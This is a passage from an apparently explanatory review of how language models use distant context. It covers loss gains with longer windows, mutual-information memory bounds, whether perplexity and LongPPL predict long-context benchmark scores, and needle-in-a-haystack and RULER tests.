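O'Connor and Andreas repeated some of the tests on a model trained on normal text. Deleting classes of words hurt predictions much more than in the original tests, which confirms that strange input inflates the measured effect. Sun and colleagues also altered text only at test time, yet they found almost no effect, so the Routing Transformer made little use of distant word order, though another model might have used it.

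### Gains up to 64,000 tokens

More recent models continue to improve well beyond 2,000 tokens. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, tested three models with six or seven billion parameters, whose developers had extended their context windows to at least 100,000 tokens in different ways. They measured the loss on six books from PG-19 and doubled the available context from 2,000 tokens up to 64,000. They call their results perplexities, but by their own formula the figures are average losses. Assuming natural logarithms, the reductions in bits per token are:

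| Context extended | Yi | YaRN | LongLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 tokens | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| **2,000 to 64,000** | **0.130** | **0.123** | **0.156** |

The total is 4 to 5 per cent of the loss at 2,000 tokens. Six books are a small sample, and all are old and freely available online, so the models may have trained on them. If so, more context could help because a model recognises a book it has partly memorised, not because it uses what the book says.

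When Hu and colleagues extended the context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, the loss fell on 53 to 55 per cent of tokens. They had expected only a few tokens to benefit, such as those that an author had foreshadowed, and they conclude that a large share benefit from distant text. But the loss rose on 44 to 45 per cent of tokens, so most of the changes may have been small. The counts aren't enough to tell whether the average gain comes from many small improvements or a few large ones.

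Nouns and adjectives gained the most from the added text, while function words and punctuation generally gained the least. The first piece of a split word usually gained more than later pieces, probably because a model can predict the rest of "Anselm" from "Ans", though Sun and colleagues found that long context helped later pieces too. Hu and colleagues counted how often the five-token phrase ending in each predicted token appeared in the added text, relative to the text the model already had. The higher this relative frequency, the more the loss tended to fall, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.53.

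They also found that longer contexts made the models more confident, even in their wrong predictions, and suggested that overconfidence may partly explain the lower loss. It can't be the whole explanation, because greater confidence lowers the average loss only if the model is right often enough to justify it.

### Loss at each position in a text

Another way to measure the value of context is to plot the loss against token position. Later tokens have more text before them, so a falling curve suggests that the model benefits from the extra text. Unlike truncation, this method compares predictions of different tokens, so it is reliable only when averaged over many texts.

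*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports how loss changes with a token's position in inputs of 1,024 tokens. The loss followed a power law, meaning that it fell by about the same percentage each time the position doubled. Each doubling takes twice as many tokens as the last, so the gain from each additional token quickly becomes tiny. Models learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones. The paper suggests that the power law may come from how correlations in language weaken with distance, or from the architecture and the optimiser.

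*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) helps to separate these explanations. For text and video frames, the loss approached a constant along a power law. The loss for images, which the models predicted pixel by pixel, did not follow this pattern. It was highest at the first pixels and near the centre of the picture, where the subject of a photograph often is. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the data and doesn't follow from sequential prediction alone.

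Cagnetta and colleagues measured the curve for text more precisely in 2026. They write Hₙ for the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, and H∞ for the value it would approach with unlimited context. Their assumption is that

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The left-hand side is the remaining gain in prediction that text more than n tokens back could provide. The exponent γ, estimated from the losses of the best-trained models, is 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. On TinyStories, three transformer designs gave consistent values. With the WikiText exponent, doubling the context captures about 17 per cent of the remaining gain, and multiplying it by ten captures about 46 per cent. Both exponents come from fits to short contexts, so applying them to thousands of tokens is an extrapolation.

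At that rate, the gain per doubling should fall to just under half its size after four more doublings, but in Hu and colleagues' measurements it fell to about 30 per cent. Part of the difference arises because their average includes the first 32,000 tokens of each book, which can't benefit from a window longer than that. Given how different the texts and models are, the two sets of results agree fairly well.

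Cagnetta and colleagues also explain why a model may not learn to use distant text even when it would help. To learn that one word makes another more likely n tokens later, a model needs enough examples to distinguish the connection from chance. The strength of the strongest correlations at that distance is proportional to n^(−β), while the random noise in a training set of P tokens is proportional to 1/√P. A connection becomes detectable when its correlation exceeds the noise, so the greatest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). If β were 1, for example, doubling that distance would take four times as much text. This calculation uses pairs of individual tokens, but a model that has learned a general rule for finding names may not need separate evidence at every distance.

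Position curves can also mislead when they extend past the training length. *Screening Is Enough* (Nakanishi, 2026) plots perplexity for models with 1.3 billion parameters up to about 131,000 tokens, 32 times the length of their training sequences. The ordinary transformer's predictions got worse beyond its training length. YaRN delayed this, but its stronger settings made predictions worse at shorter lengths. Nakanishi's own design, which can give irrelevant tokens exactly zero weight, kept perplexity low throughout. The text was equally informative in every case, so the differences between these curves come from the models. A curve that stays low also doesn't prove that a model is using the distant text, as StreamingLLM showed.

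### Information shared by two blocks of text

The power laws above describe how much the past reveals about one token. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L2M*, argue that this is the wrong quantity for judging how much a model must remember. They compare two kinds of mutual information:

- *Two-point* mutual information is what one token reveals about another token d positions away. In natural text it falls as a power of d.
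- *Bipartite* mutual information is what one whole block of text reveals about the block that follows it. In natural text it grows as the blocks get longer.

The information shared by two distant tokens can differ greatly from the information shared by two blocks of text. If a sequence repeats one random word forever, any two tokens share all their information at any distance. A model needs to store only that word, and two blocks share no more information than two neighbouring tokens do, even though long-range dependence looks extreme when measured between pairs of tokens. Measuring pairs can also fail to detect a dependence. If a third digit is 1 exactly when two earlier random digits differ, neither earlier digit alone gives any information about it, but together they determine it.

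Chen and colleagues also constructed two artificial sources with the same two-point information at every distance they compared, so measuring pairs of tokens could not tell the sources apart. The information shared by two blocks grew as a power of their length in one source, but only as the logarithm of their length in the other.

To measure shared information in real text, they used Llama 3.1 405B as a substitute for the unknown true probabilities. They split a passage into a first half X and a second half Y, and compared the model's total loss on Y with and without X:

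estimated I(X; Y) = loss on Y alone − loss on Y after X

This is the truncation method applied to a whole block, so the estimate is again too low if the model uses X badly. The model also treats Y on its own as the start of a document, when Y usually begins in mid-sentence, so Chen and colleagues corrected the first two tokens using word counts. They checked the estimate with a second estimator, which compares the loss on Y after its own first half with the loss on Y after first halves from other passages.

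On both PG-19 and Wikipedia, the shared information grew as a power of the passage length L, over thousands of tokens:

I(X; Y) ∝ L^β

(This β is unrelated to the one in Cagnetta and colleagues' formula.) Splitting passages unequally gave fitted exponents from about 0.6 to 0.83. An exponent of 0.8 means that doubling the length multiplies the shared information by about 1.7. Earlier estimates ranged from 0.5, using passages of up to 100 characters, to 0.95, using file compression on millions of tokens.

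Chen and colleagues think their exponents are too low, because even a very large model probably misses more of the connections in longer passages. Two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3, gave lower estimates for long passages, which fits this explanation. Cagnetta and colleagues' results give some independent support for Chen and colleagues' range. If the remaining gain for one token falls as n^(−γ), adding it up over a block gives shared information that grows as n^(1 − γ). The exponent 1 − γ is 0.68 for TinyStories and 0.74 for WikiText, both well inside that range.

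### How much a model has to remember

Chen and colleagues use this growth to derive a condition on a model's memory. When a model moves from the first half of a passage to the second, it can use only the information about the first half that it has stored as numbers, and s bits of storage can hold at most s bits of that information. The storage must therefore grow at least as fast as L^β for a model to capture all the shared information in longer and longer passages.

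A standard transformer meets this condition because it stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows in proportion to L. Recurrent networks and newer state space models such as Mamba have a fixed-size state. A long enough text contains more shared information than that state can hold, and holding more requires a larger model.

Chen and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models on 4,096-token passages from PG-19. A transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million had similar losses at early positions, but the transformer had lower loss at later ones. A transformer with 355 million parameters had higher loss than a Mamba model more than twice its size at the start of the passage, but matched it by the end. The transformers' growing advantage at later positions fits the theory, although the condition doesn't predict the length at which a particular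 Mamba model should fall behind.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It guarantees that a transformer has room to store page 1, but the model may still not learn during training to retrieve the right name.

### What this does to the short-memory theorem

Sharan and colleagues' bound is I/n, where I is the information that past and future share. If this information keeps growing as texts get longer, I has no single finite value for language in general.

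For a text of limited length, the bound still holds but may be too loose to be useful. One of Chen and colleagues' fitted curves, for an unequal split, is 2.01 × L^0.79 in natural-logarithm units. Extending it to an 80,000-token novel, far beyond the lengths they measured, gives about 22,000 bits. For a predictor that sees the last 4,000 tokens, the bound on the extra loss would then be 5.4 bits per token, more than the entire loss of the models that Hu and colleagues tested. To guarantee an extra loss below 0.01 bits per token, the window would need to be 2.2 million tokens, about 27 times the length of the novel.

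A more careful version of the bound survives. One step of the proof replaces the information that the past shares with the next n tokens by the larger quantity I. Without that step, the bound is

average extra loss ≤ I(past; next n tokens) / n

If the shared information grows as n^0.8, the bound falls as n^(−0.2). Doubling the window then lowers the bound by only 13 per cent instead of by half, and the window must be 32 times as long to halve the bound.

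This weakens the theoretical case that a short memory is enough for language. But the power law gives the pretraining view only limited support. An exponent below 1 means that the shared information grows more slowly than the text, so the average amount per token still shrinks towards zero.

### The size of the signal and where it falls

Hu and colleagues give the best available estimate for books, which is that extending the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens improves next-token prediction by 0.12 to 0.16 bits per token. Over an 80,000-token novel, 0.13 bits per token adds up to about 10,000 bits. Text more than 32,000 tokens back contributes only about a tenth of this, or 1,000 bits.

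A model that ignored everything more than 2,000 tokens back would therefore have a noticeably higher loss than one that used it well. An optimiser that gets within 0.005 bits of the minimum could not produce such a model. But it could produce one that uses distant text for most purposes and loses track of minor characters, since even 100 forgotten names at seven bits each would raise the average loss on the novel by only 0.009 bits. That is less than the chance variation between training runs, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* puts at about 0.07 bits (0.05 in natural-logarithm units) for its small models.

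The gain is very uneven across tokens. It falls mainly on nouns, adjectives, rare words and phrases that occurred earlier, and is larger in novels than in magazines. Hu and colleagues' results show a gain of about 0.07 bits per token between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and Sun and colleagues found that a tenth of tokens had last appeared at that distance. As a rough guide, if all of the gain fell on those tokens, each would gain 0.7 bits on average. A few would gain much more, like the chapter number that changed by over 14 bits, and many would gain almost nothing because local text already made them easy to predict.

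## Whether loss predicts long-context ability when models are compared

Studies conflict on whether models with lower loss are also better at long-context tasks. Developers need to compare methods of extending a model's context window, and measuring perplexity on long documents takes little compute. Many papers have cited low perplexity as proof that a model can handle 32,000 tokens or more. But the best estimate for books is that text more than 2,000 tokens back lowers loss by only about 0.13 bits per token, and two models' losses can differ by nearly that much because one uses local text better.

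### Low perplexity with poor recall

In *Giraffe*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2023) compared ways of extending the 2,048-token context window of Meta's LLaMA-13B. They trained each version further on samples of 4,096 tokens until its loss levelled off, then tested it on longer inputs. Two versions used linear scaling, which divides every position by a fixed number, here 4 or 16, so that a long text fits into the range of positions the model was originally trained on. Another used what the team calls a truncated basis, which keeps RoPE's fast rotations and replaces the slower ones with a single slow rotation or none.

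In the first of three tests, a model reads a long list of named lines and has to give the number on one of them. In the other two, it answers questions about a Wikipedia article. For one of these, the team replaced the number that answers the question wherever it appeared, so a model that relied on what it remembered from training would answer incorrectly.

| | Scaling by 4 | Scaling by 16 | Truncated basis |
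|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with 512 tokens | 4.06 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Perplexity with 4,000 tokens | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.46 |
| Perplexity with 8,000 tokens | 3.79 | 3.97 | 3.78 |
| Finding a line, 7,100 tokens | 36% | 40% | 4% |
| Questions with altered numbers, 7,500 tokens | 62% | 70% | 46% |
| Other questions, 7,600 tokens | 46% | 45% | 36% |

At about 8,000 tokens, the truncated model had the lowest perplexity and the worst score on every test. Its loss was only about 0.004 bits per token lower than that of scaling by 4, so those two were effectively tied on loss. Scaling by 16 shows the mismatch between loss and test scores more clearly, because its loss was 0.07 bits per token higher than the truncated model's, but it found the right line ten times as often.

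The truncated model already led by 0.1 bits with 512 tokens of input, where there was no distant text to use, and its lead shrank at longer lengths. Its good perplexity therefore came mostly from better local prediction, which hid its weakness at longer range.

Perplexity was very high when the model failed completely. With 16,000 tokens, scaling by 4 gave a perplexity of 14,902, and at about that length the model got nothing right on any of the three tests. The task scores are also noisy. For scaling by 4, one table in the paper gives 36 per cent on the line test at 7,100 tokens, and another gives 64 per cent for what appears to be the same setting. The truncated model scored 4 per cent in both.

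Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, compared three models with long context windows on tasks such as question answering and summarising. The models' perplexities were inconsistent with their results on most tasks. LLaMA 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to theirs. The team concludes that perplexity mainly reflects how well a model uses local text, and suggests that this is also why ALiBi, which favours nearby text, keeps perplexity low on inputs longer than those a model was trained on. With only three models, a mismatch in ranking could easily arise by chance, so the LLaMA 2 result is more informative.

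### One base model extended in ten ways

In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier studies had found a mismatch between loss and long-context ability because they compared models that differed in too many ways. They started every method from the same copy of LLaMA 2 7B and mostly aimed for a context window of 32,000 tokens. The methods that needed further training all used a billion tokens from the same mixture of text.

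Methods with exact attention change only RoPE's rotations, so each token can still attend to every earlier token. Methods with approximate attention save computation by restricting each token to a selection of the text, either during training or when the model is in use. The table gives perplexity on PG-19 books at 32,000 tokens, the average score on LongBench (a collection of tasks such as question answering and summarising) and the RULER score at 32,000 tokens.

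| Method | Attention | Perplexity | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK, trained at 32,000 tokens | exact | 5.79 | 35.3 | 59.4 |
| CLEX | exact | 5.82 | 33.5 | 52.2 |
| YaRN | exact | 5.93 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| NTK, trained at 64,000 tokens | exact | 5.93 | 34.3 | 60.0 |
| Linear scaling | exact | 5.95 | 33.5 | 57.7 |
| Self-Extend (no training) | approximate | 6.11 | 33.6 | 29.5 |
| LM-Infinite (no training) | approximate | 6.71 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
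| Landmark | approximate | 8.13 | 28.2 | 13.6 |
| LongLoRA | approximate | 9.89 | 23.3 | 3.5 |
| NTK (no training) | exact | 14.52 | 25.5 | 0.7 |

Lu and colleagues report that perplexity generally correlates with task performance for exact attention, though some approximate methods fit the trend less well. They conclude that perplexity is still a useful general measure, even for long inputs. Their figures support this. Across all ten methods, the correlation between loss and RULER score is about −0.80, meaning that lower loss tends to go with a higher score.

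Much of that correlation comes from methods that failed badly. The five exact methods with further training have perplexities between 5.79 and 5.95, a range of 0.04 bits per token. Their RULER scores range from 37 to 60, and the correlation between these scores and loss is close to zero. YaRN and the NTK model trained at 64,000 tokens have the same perplexity but differ by 23 points on RULER. Five models are too few to estimate the correlation reliably, but they are the ones a developer would seriously consider.

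LongBench can't show whether loss predicts long-context ability, because its inputs average only about 7,400 tokens. Even with the middle of each long input cut out, the original LLaMA 2 scored 32.9, nearly as high as most of the models with extended context windows.

With approximate methods, loss can be an even worse guide to recall. LM-Infinite works much like StreamingLLM, with a window of 4,096 recent tokens. Its perplexity at 32,000 tokens was only 0.2 bits per token worse than the best model's, but it could retrieve little from outside that window. Lu and colleagues recommend also testing such methods on tasks at several lengths.

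They repeated part of the study with Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, and measured perplexity on mathematical documents. Self-Extend had a perplexity of 3.48, and the NTK model trained at 64,000 tokens had 3.47. On RULER, Self-Extend scored 7.8 and the NTK model scored 25.7.

Lu and colleagues also plotted the loss at each position in a document. Beyond 4,000 tokens, both YaRN and NTK had lower loss than LLaMA 2 given the text in separate 4,000-token pieces. Very late in the text, YaRN's loss rose back to about LLaMA 2's level, while NTK's stayed lower. Averaging over the whole document hides much of this difference.

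### Averaging over key tokens

If loss predicts long-context ability poorly because most tokens don't depend on distant text, a researcher could average the loss over only the tokens that do. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* They used LongEval, where a model has to find a named line in a list, as in *Giraffe*'s task. The expected answer repeats the wording of the question and ends with a five-digit number. Any competent model can predict the wording from the question, so only the digits show whether it found the right line.

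If an answer has 20 tokens, five of them digits, and a model predicts the wording perfectly but guesses each digit at random, its perplexity is 10 on the digits and 1.8 on the whole answer. Fang and colleagues measured perplexity separately on the digits and on the other tokens for two models, with inputs of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. As the input grew, perplexity on the digits closely tracked each model's accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens hardly varied with it.

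Ordinary text has no marked answers, so they needed another way to find the key tokens. Their method gives a strong model, the evaluator, each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last K tokens. The long-short difference is

LSD = log p(token | all preceding text) − log p(token | last K tokens)

A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

- Its LSD is greater than 2. With natural logarithms, this means that distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable.
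- Its log probability with all the preceding text is greater than −2, which means a probability above about 0.135. This excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full text.

If page 1 raised the probability of "Anselm" on page 200 from 1/1024 to 1/4, the name would qualify. If the probability rose only to 1/8, the name would narrowly fail the second condition.

Fang and colleagues checked the conditions on LongEval, where they knew which tokens were answers. The first condition alone separated answer tokens from other tokens with 85.6 per cent accuracy, and both together reached 98.2 per cent. In a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10 per cent of tokens had an LSD above 2, and most were below 0.5. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that doubling the context improves predictions for more than 40 per cent of tokens in almost all settings, because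 that figure includes improvements of any size. More context seems to help slightly with many tokens and a great deal with a few.

LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test on the key tokens alone. If there are m of them,

LongPPL = exp( −(1/m) × sum of log p(token | all preceding text) over the key tokens )

The evaluator chooses the tokens, but the probabilities in this formula come from the model under test. In the main experiment, K was 4,096, so "distant" means more than 4,096 tokens back. The evaluator was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a large model from Alibaba, and the text was 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens. Fang and colleagues calculated LongPPL for nine models from several developers and compared it with the models' scores on three collections of tasks. A useful measure should have a correlation near −1 with those scores.

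| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL with gradual weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The version with gradual weights keeps every token in the average but gives more weight to those that gain from distant text. It did much worse as a measure, perhaps because so many tokens in the average still depend only on local text. The team also proposes LongCE, a training objective based on the same weights.

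The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary perplexity. The nine models differ in training data, size and vocabulary, and vocabulary affects perplexity. LongPPL partly corrects for vocabulary, because Fang and colleagues keep only the key tokens that match in both vocabularies when two models' vocabularies differ.

### The choice of evaluator

One objection to LongPPL is that another model, the evaluator, is used to select the tokens that count. If the evaluator doesn't detect a subtle dependence, such as a character acting on a promise from 100 pages earlier, the tokens involved are left out of the average. The second condition makes this worse by excluding any token that the evaluator can't predict well. LongPPL may therefore measure easy uses of distant text, such as repeating a name, better than uses that require inference.

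Fang and colleagues' results address part of the objection. When they replaced the 72-billion-parameter evaluator with Llama 3.1 8B, from a different developer, the correlations were −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90, so the results don't depend on one evaluator. Changing the thresholds usually made little difference, though loosening the first condition alone weakened the correlation with RULER to −0.69.

The method failed when each model chose its own key tokens, probably because a model that rarely uses distant text is then tested only on the few tokens where it does. LongPPL therefore needs an outside evaluator that is already good at using long context, which could be a problem for a developer whose new model is better than any available evaluator.

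LongPPL isn't better for every purpose either. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) examines which styles of written-out reasoning work best for Gemma 3 4B. In this comparison, ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62. The reasoning texts were short, so they gave LongPPL little use of distant text to measure.

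### Twenty-six models trained on the same text

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, ran a much larger controlled comparison. They pretrained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, the OlmPool collection, on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, with the same vocabulary and learning rate. They then extended each model's context in the same way, by training on 10 billion tokens in sequences of 64,000. The work took about 170,000 GPU-hours on high-end processors.

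The models differ mainly in four design choices, all of which developers have used in the Llama, Qwen or Olmo families:

- Query-key normalisation (QK norm) rescales the queries and keys before the model multiplies them, which makes training more stable.
- Grouped-query attention makes several queries share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.
- Sliding-window attention limits three of every four layers to the last 4,096 tokens, which also saves memory.
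- Pretraining on sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 makes training faster.

Bertsch and colleagues tested the extended models on RULER and on HELMET, a collection that adds tasks such as question answering and ranking documents. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, HELMET scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and RULER scores from about 45 to 68. They then examined how well various measurements predicted these scores.

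They express the answer as R², the share of the variation in scores that a predictor accounts for. Suppose we knew nothing about a model and guessed the pool's average HELMET score, about 45. Our guesses would typically be wrong by 6.4 points. If we know each model's loss, we can fit a straight line and use it to make better guesses. Then

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors using the line) / (sum of squared errors using the average)

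R² ranges from 0, where the line predicts scores no better than their average does, to 1, where it predicts every score exactly. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so the correlation of −0.80 in Lu and colleagues' data gives an R² of 0.64. The typical errors in the table follow from the R² values and the spread of the individual scores.

| Predictor of HELMET score at 32,000 tokens | R² | Typical error |
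|---|---|---|
| None (guess the average) | 0 | 6.4 points |
| Loss at the end of context extension | 0.06 | 6.2 |
| Average result on 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 | 5.4 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, before extension | 0.32 | 5.2 |
| Perplexity on WikiText, before extension | 0.39 | 5.0 |
| Number of the four design choices present | 0.67 | 3.7 |

Loss during context extension barely predicted long-context ability, even though the models were then training on long documents. Loss on WikiText was the best predictor among 11 text samples, so its figure is probably partly due to luck. Loss on samples of academic writing and code, which people usually expect to contain many long-range dependencies, had R² values between 0.01 and 0.20.

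A count of the design choices predicted the scores better than a formula that weighted each choice separately. When Bertsch and colleagues predicted each model's score from the other 25, the count still had an R² of 0.61. However, they built the pool to vary in these choices, and the count would explain none of the variation in scores among models with the same architecture.

### How the design choices interact

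Most of the choices did little harm individually. Sliding windows and shorter pretraining sequences each lowered the HELMET score by one or two points on average. QK norm mattered more. Removing it from Olmo 3's design and reordering another normalisation step together raised the score by 6 points, while making the reverse changes to Llama 3's design lowered it by 3.8.

Combining these choices lowered scores much more. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. The lowest-scoring model in the pool combined grouped-query attention, sliding windows and QK norm applied separately to each attention head. Adding a fourth choice to three others didn't always lower the score further, perhaps because some of the choices restrict attention in overlapping ways.

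Long-context scores also varied by chance. Bertsch and colleagues trained four pairs of models that differed only in their random starting parameters. Loss barely changed within a pair, but the long-context scores shifted by an average of 7.7 per cent of the pool's range, or about two points on HELMET. Two otherwise identical models scored 42.9 and 47.4. D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of underspecification in image classifiers, and here it affects how models use context. Because of this variation, a single comparison can't establish an effect of one or two points.

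To look for a cause, the team measured attention on 100 long documents, including books, legal texts and government reports. They recorded how much weight went to the first 100 tokens and used entropy to measure how widely each attention head spread its weight. Models that put more weight on the first tokens tended to do better on HELMET, with an R² of 0.38. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the first tokens absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere, as Xiao and colleagues had proposed. Models with QK norm tended to put less weight on the first tokens.

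They also associate higher entropy with better long-context performance and report that QK norm lowered entropy. An earlier study they cite found higher entropy in models with QK norm, so this part of the explanation is unsettled. When the team hid a fact in the documents, models with QK norm gave it less attention while processing them. But this attention was at best slightly correlated with task scores, and the heads that retrieve facts during generation looked similar across the pool. The attention measurements therefore don't yet explain why some designs do so much better.

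### Longer training

Bertsch and colleagues extended three designs (Llama 3's, Olmo 3's and the worst in the pool) with 1 billion, 10 billion and 50 billion tokens. All three improved with more training, but the gaps between them stayed about the same. After 50 billion tokens, the worst design still performed worse than Llama 3's design had after 1 billion.

Longer pretraining didn't close the gap either. The team extended the context window of two designs after 70 billion, 140 billion, 280 billion and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The better design stayed ahead throughout, and the gap was smallest at 70 billion. In another test, they used YaRN and extended the window in two steps. All three models did worse than with the standard recipe, but their order was the same.

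Within the range that the experiments covered, further next-token training did not make up for a design that handles distant text badly. This does not refute the view that a low enough loss forces a model to use distant text. Even 2 trillion tokens is far less than the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3.1, and nobody knows how close the models were to the minimum loss.

### What LongPPL measured in the same models

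Bertsch and colleagues also calculated LongPPL for every extended model and report that it correlates closely with HELMET and RULER. The individual figures give a correlation of −0.81 with HELMET (R² = 0.65). LongPPL therefore predicts HELMET scores about as well as counting the design choices does, and far better than the loss during extension does. Ordinary perplexity on the 11 text samples predicted both LongPPL and the task scores poorly.

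LongPPL and HELMET still rank some models differently. All 15 models with sliding windows have a worse LongPPL (4.23 to 5.21) than any of the 11 without (3.41 to 3.85). Yet one sliding-window model, with a LongPPL of 4.28, has the third-best HELMET score in the pool, 53.7. The correlation between LongPPL and HELMET scores is −0.78 among models with sliding windows and −0.62 among those without. LongPPL therefore depends strongly on whether a model uses sliding windows, while their effect on HELMET scores depends on the model's other design choices.

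### Explaining the disagreement

The findings conflict partly because of the range of losses being compared. The losses of Lu and colleagues' ten methods span 1.3 bits per token, and several of the methods hardly work on long inputs. A loss that much higher usually means that the model has broken down, so it fails at tasks too. Among their five trained models with exact attention, whose losses lie within 0.04 bits of each other, the relationship between loss and task performance almost disappears. *Giraffe* shows the same pattern, since perplexity is enormous where models fail completely but is a misleading guide to task performance where they still work.

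Lu and colleagues' explanation, that earlier studies lacked controls, fits some of the evidence. It is a fair criticism of comparisons between models with different vocabularies and training data, including the one Fang and colleagues used to introduce LongPPL. But Pal and colleagues also started from a single base model. OlmPool controls the training data, vocabulary and extension method, and loss was still a poor guide to long-context ability.

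Using one base model probably makes loss more informative. All the extended versions begin with the same ability to predict from local text, so a difference in their losses on long documents is more likely to reflect how they handle length. When the architecture varies, local prediction can vary too, and a small advantage in local prediction can affect loss more than a large difference in the use of distant text. This effect also limits the claim by Lourie and colleagues that loss fully captures a model's capability when the training data stays the same. They tested the claim on short tasks, and it fails on the long tasks in OlmPool.

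Approximate attention is another cause, as with LM-Infinite, but not a necessary one. *Giraffe*'s models all used exact attention, and the 11 OlmPool models without sliding windows still differed widely, scoring from 42.9 to 56.4 on HELMET.

The choice of tokens has the best direct support as an explanation. LongPPL uses the same logarithmic penalty as ordinary loss, so if the penalty were the main problem, LongPPL should fail too. For the same OlmPool models, all trained on the same text, LongPPL has an R² of 0.65, while the loss during extension has an R² of 0.06. The two measures were computed on different texts as well as different tokens, so this isn't a perfect test. Fang and colleagues' LongEval experiment avoids this problem because the digits and the surrounding words came from the same answers.

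Developers can use LongPPL to assess a model only after context extension, when they have already paid for pretraining. Bertsch and colleagues' results suggest that developers can compare designs sooner by extending an early version of each candidate and testing it on long-context tasks before committing to the full run. In their experiments, the better of two designs was already ahead after 70 billion tokens of pretraining and still ahead after 2 trillion.

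## Tests that a model can pass only by using distant text

Developers can measure long-context ability directly by asking a model a question whose answer appears only in distant text. The score excludes the thousands of tokens that are easy to predict from local text. But it depends on how the tester builds the question, and a model can pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with distant text.

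### Needle in a haystack

The simplest test hides a short fact (the needle) in a long stretch of unrelated text (the haystack) and asks about it at the end. Gregory Kamradt's version from 2023, which many developers adopted, used a sentence about San Francisco. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, use a sentence that is easier to vary:

- Haystack: essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, up to the chosen length
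- Needle, somewhere among the essays: "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345."
- Question: "What is the special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text?"
- Correct answer: 12345

The tester repeats this with haystacks of different lengths and the needle at different depths. Because the number is random, the model can't work it out from general knowledge or local text. In the actual test the numbers have seven digits, so a guess would be right about once in ten million attempts. A correct answer is therefore very strong evidence that the model used the distant needle.

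Being able to retrieve the seven digits would hardly change a model's average loss, because guessing them instead adds only about 23 bits in total, or 0.0002 bits per token over an input of 128,000 tokens.

The test is easy in other ways, though. The question repeats most of the needle's words, so a model can find those words in the text and copy the number next to them. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that a needle unrelated to its surroundings is easier to retrieve, and that a reader of a real document has to combine much more evidence than a single sentence. By 2024, almost every model that Hsieh and colleagues tried scored nearly perfectly, so the simple test could no longer distinguish good models from mediocre ones.

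### Several needles, chains and counts

RULER, the collection that Hsieh and colleagues built in response, has 13 tasks of four kinds:

- Retrieval with more than one needle. The text may contain other magic numbers with different labels, which the model must ignore, or several numbers that it must all report.
- Tracing. One line of the text sets X1 to 12345, a later line sets X2 equal to X1, and another sets X3 equal to X2. The model has to list every variable whose value is 12345.
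- Aggregation. The model reads a long list of words and reports the most frequent ones. No single passage contains the answer.
- Question answering. The tester hides the paragraph that answers a question among many unrelated paragraphs.

Tracing is a simplified version of following a character through a novel. If the novel introduces Anselm on page 1, makes him the new bishop on page 60 and mentions the bishop's sister on page 200, a reader needs both earlier pages to know who she is.

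Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models, with 500 examples of each task at each length. They call a length "effective" for a model if its average score there is above 85.6 per cent, which is what Llama 2 7B scored at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten passed at that length. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 128,000 tokens |
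|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5% | 66.6% |
| Yi 34B | 200,000 | 32,000 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| LWM 7B | 1 million | under 4,000 | 82.3% | 65.0% |

These models are now old, but how they failed helps explain what the tasks measure. Yi found a single needle almost perfectly. When Hsieh and colleagues filled a 256,000-token haystack entirely with similar needles, Yi's accuracy fell by about 40 points, and it often returned a number from near the right place. Its accuracy fell by about 15 points when it was asked for eight needles instead of one.

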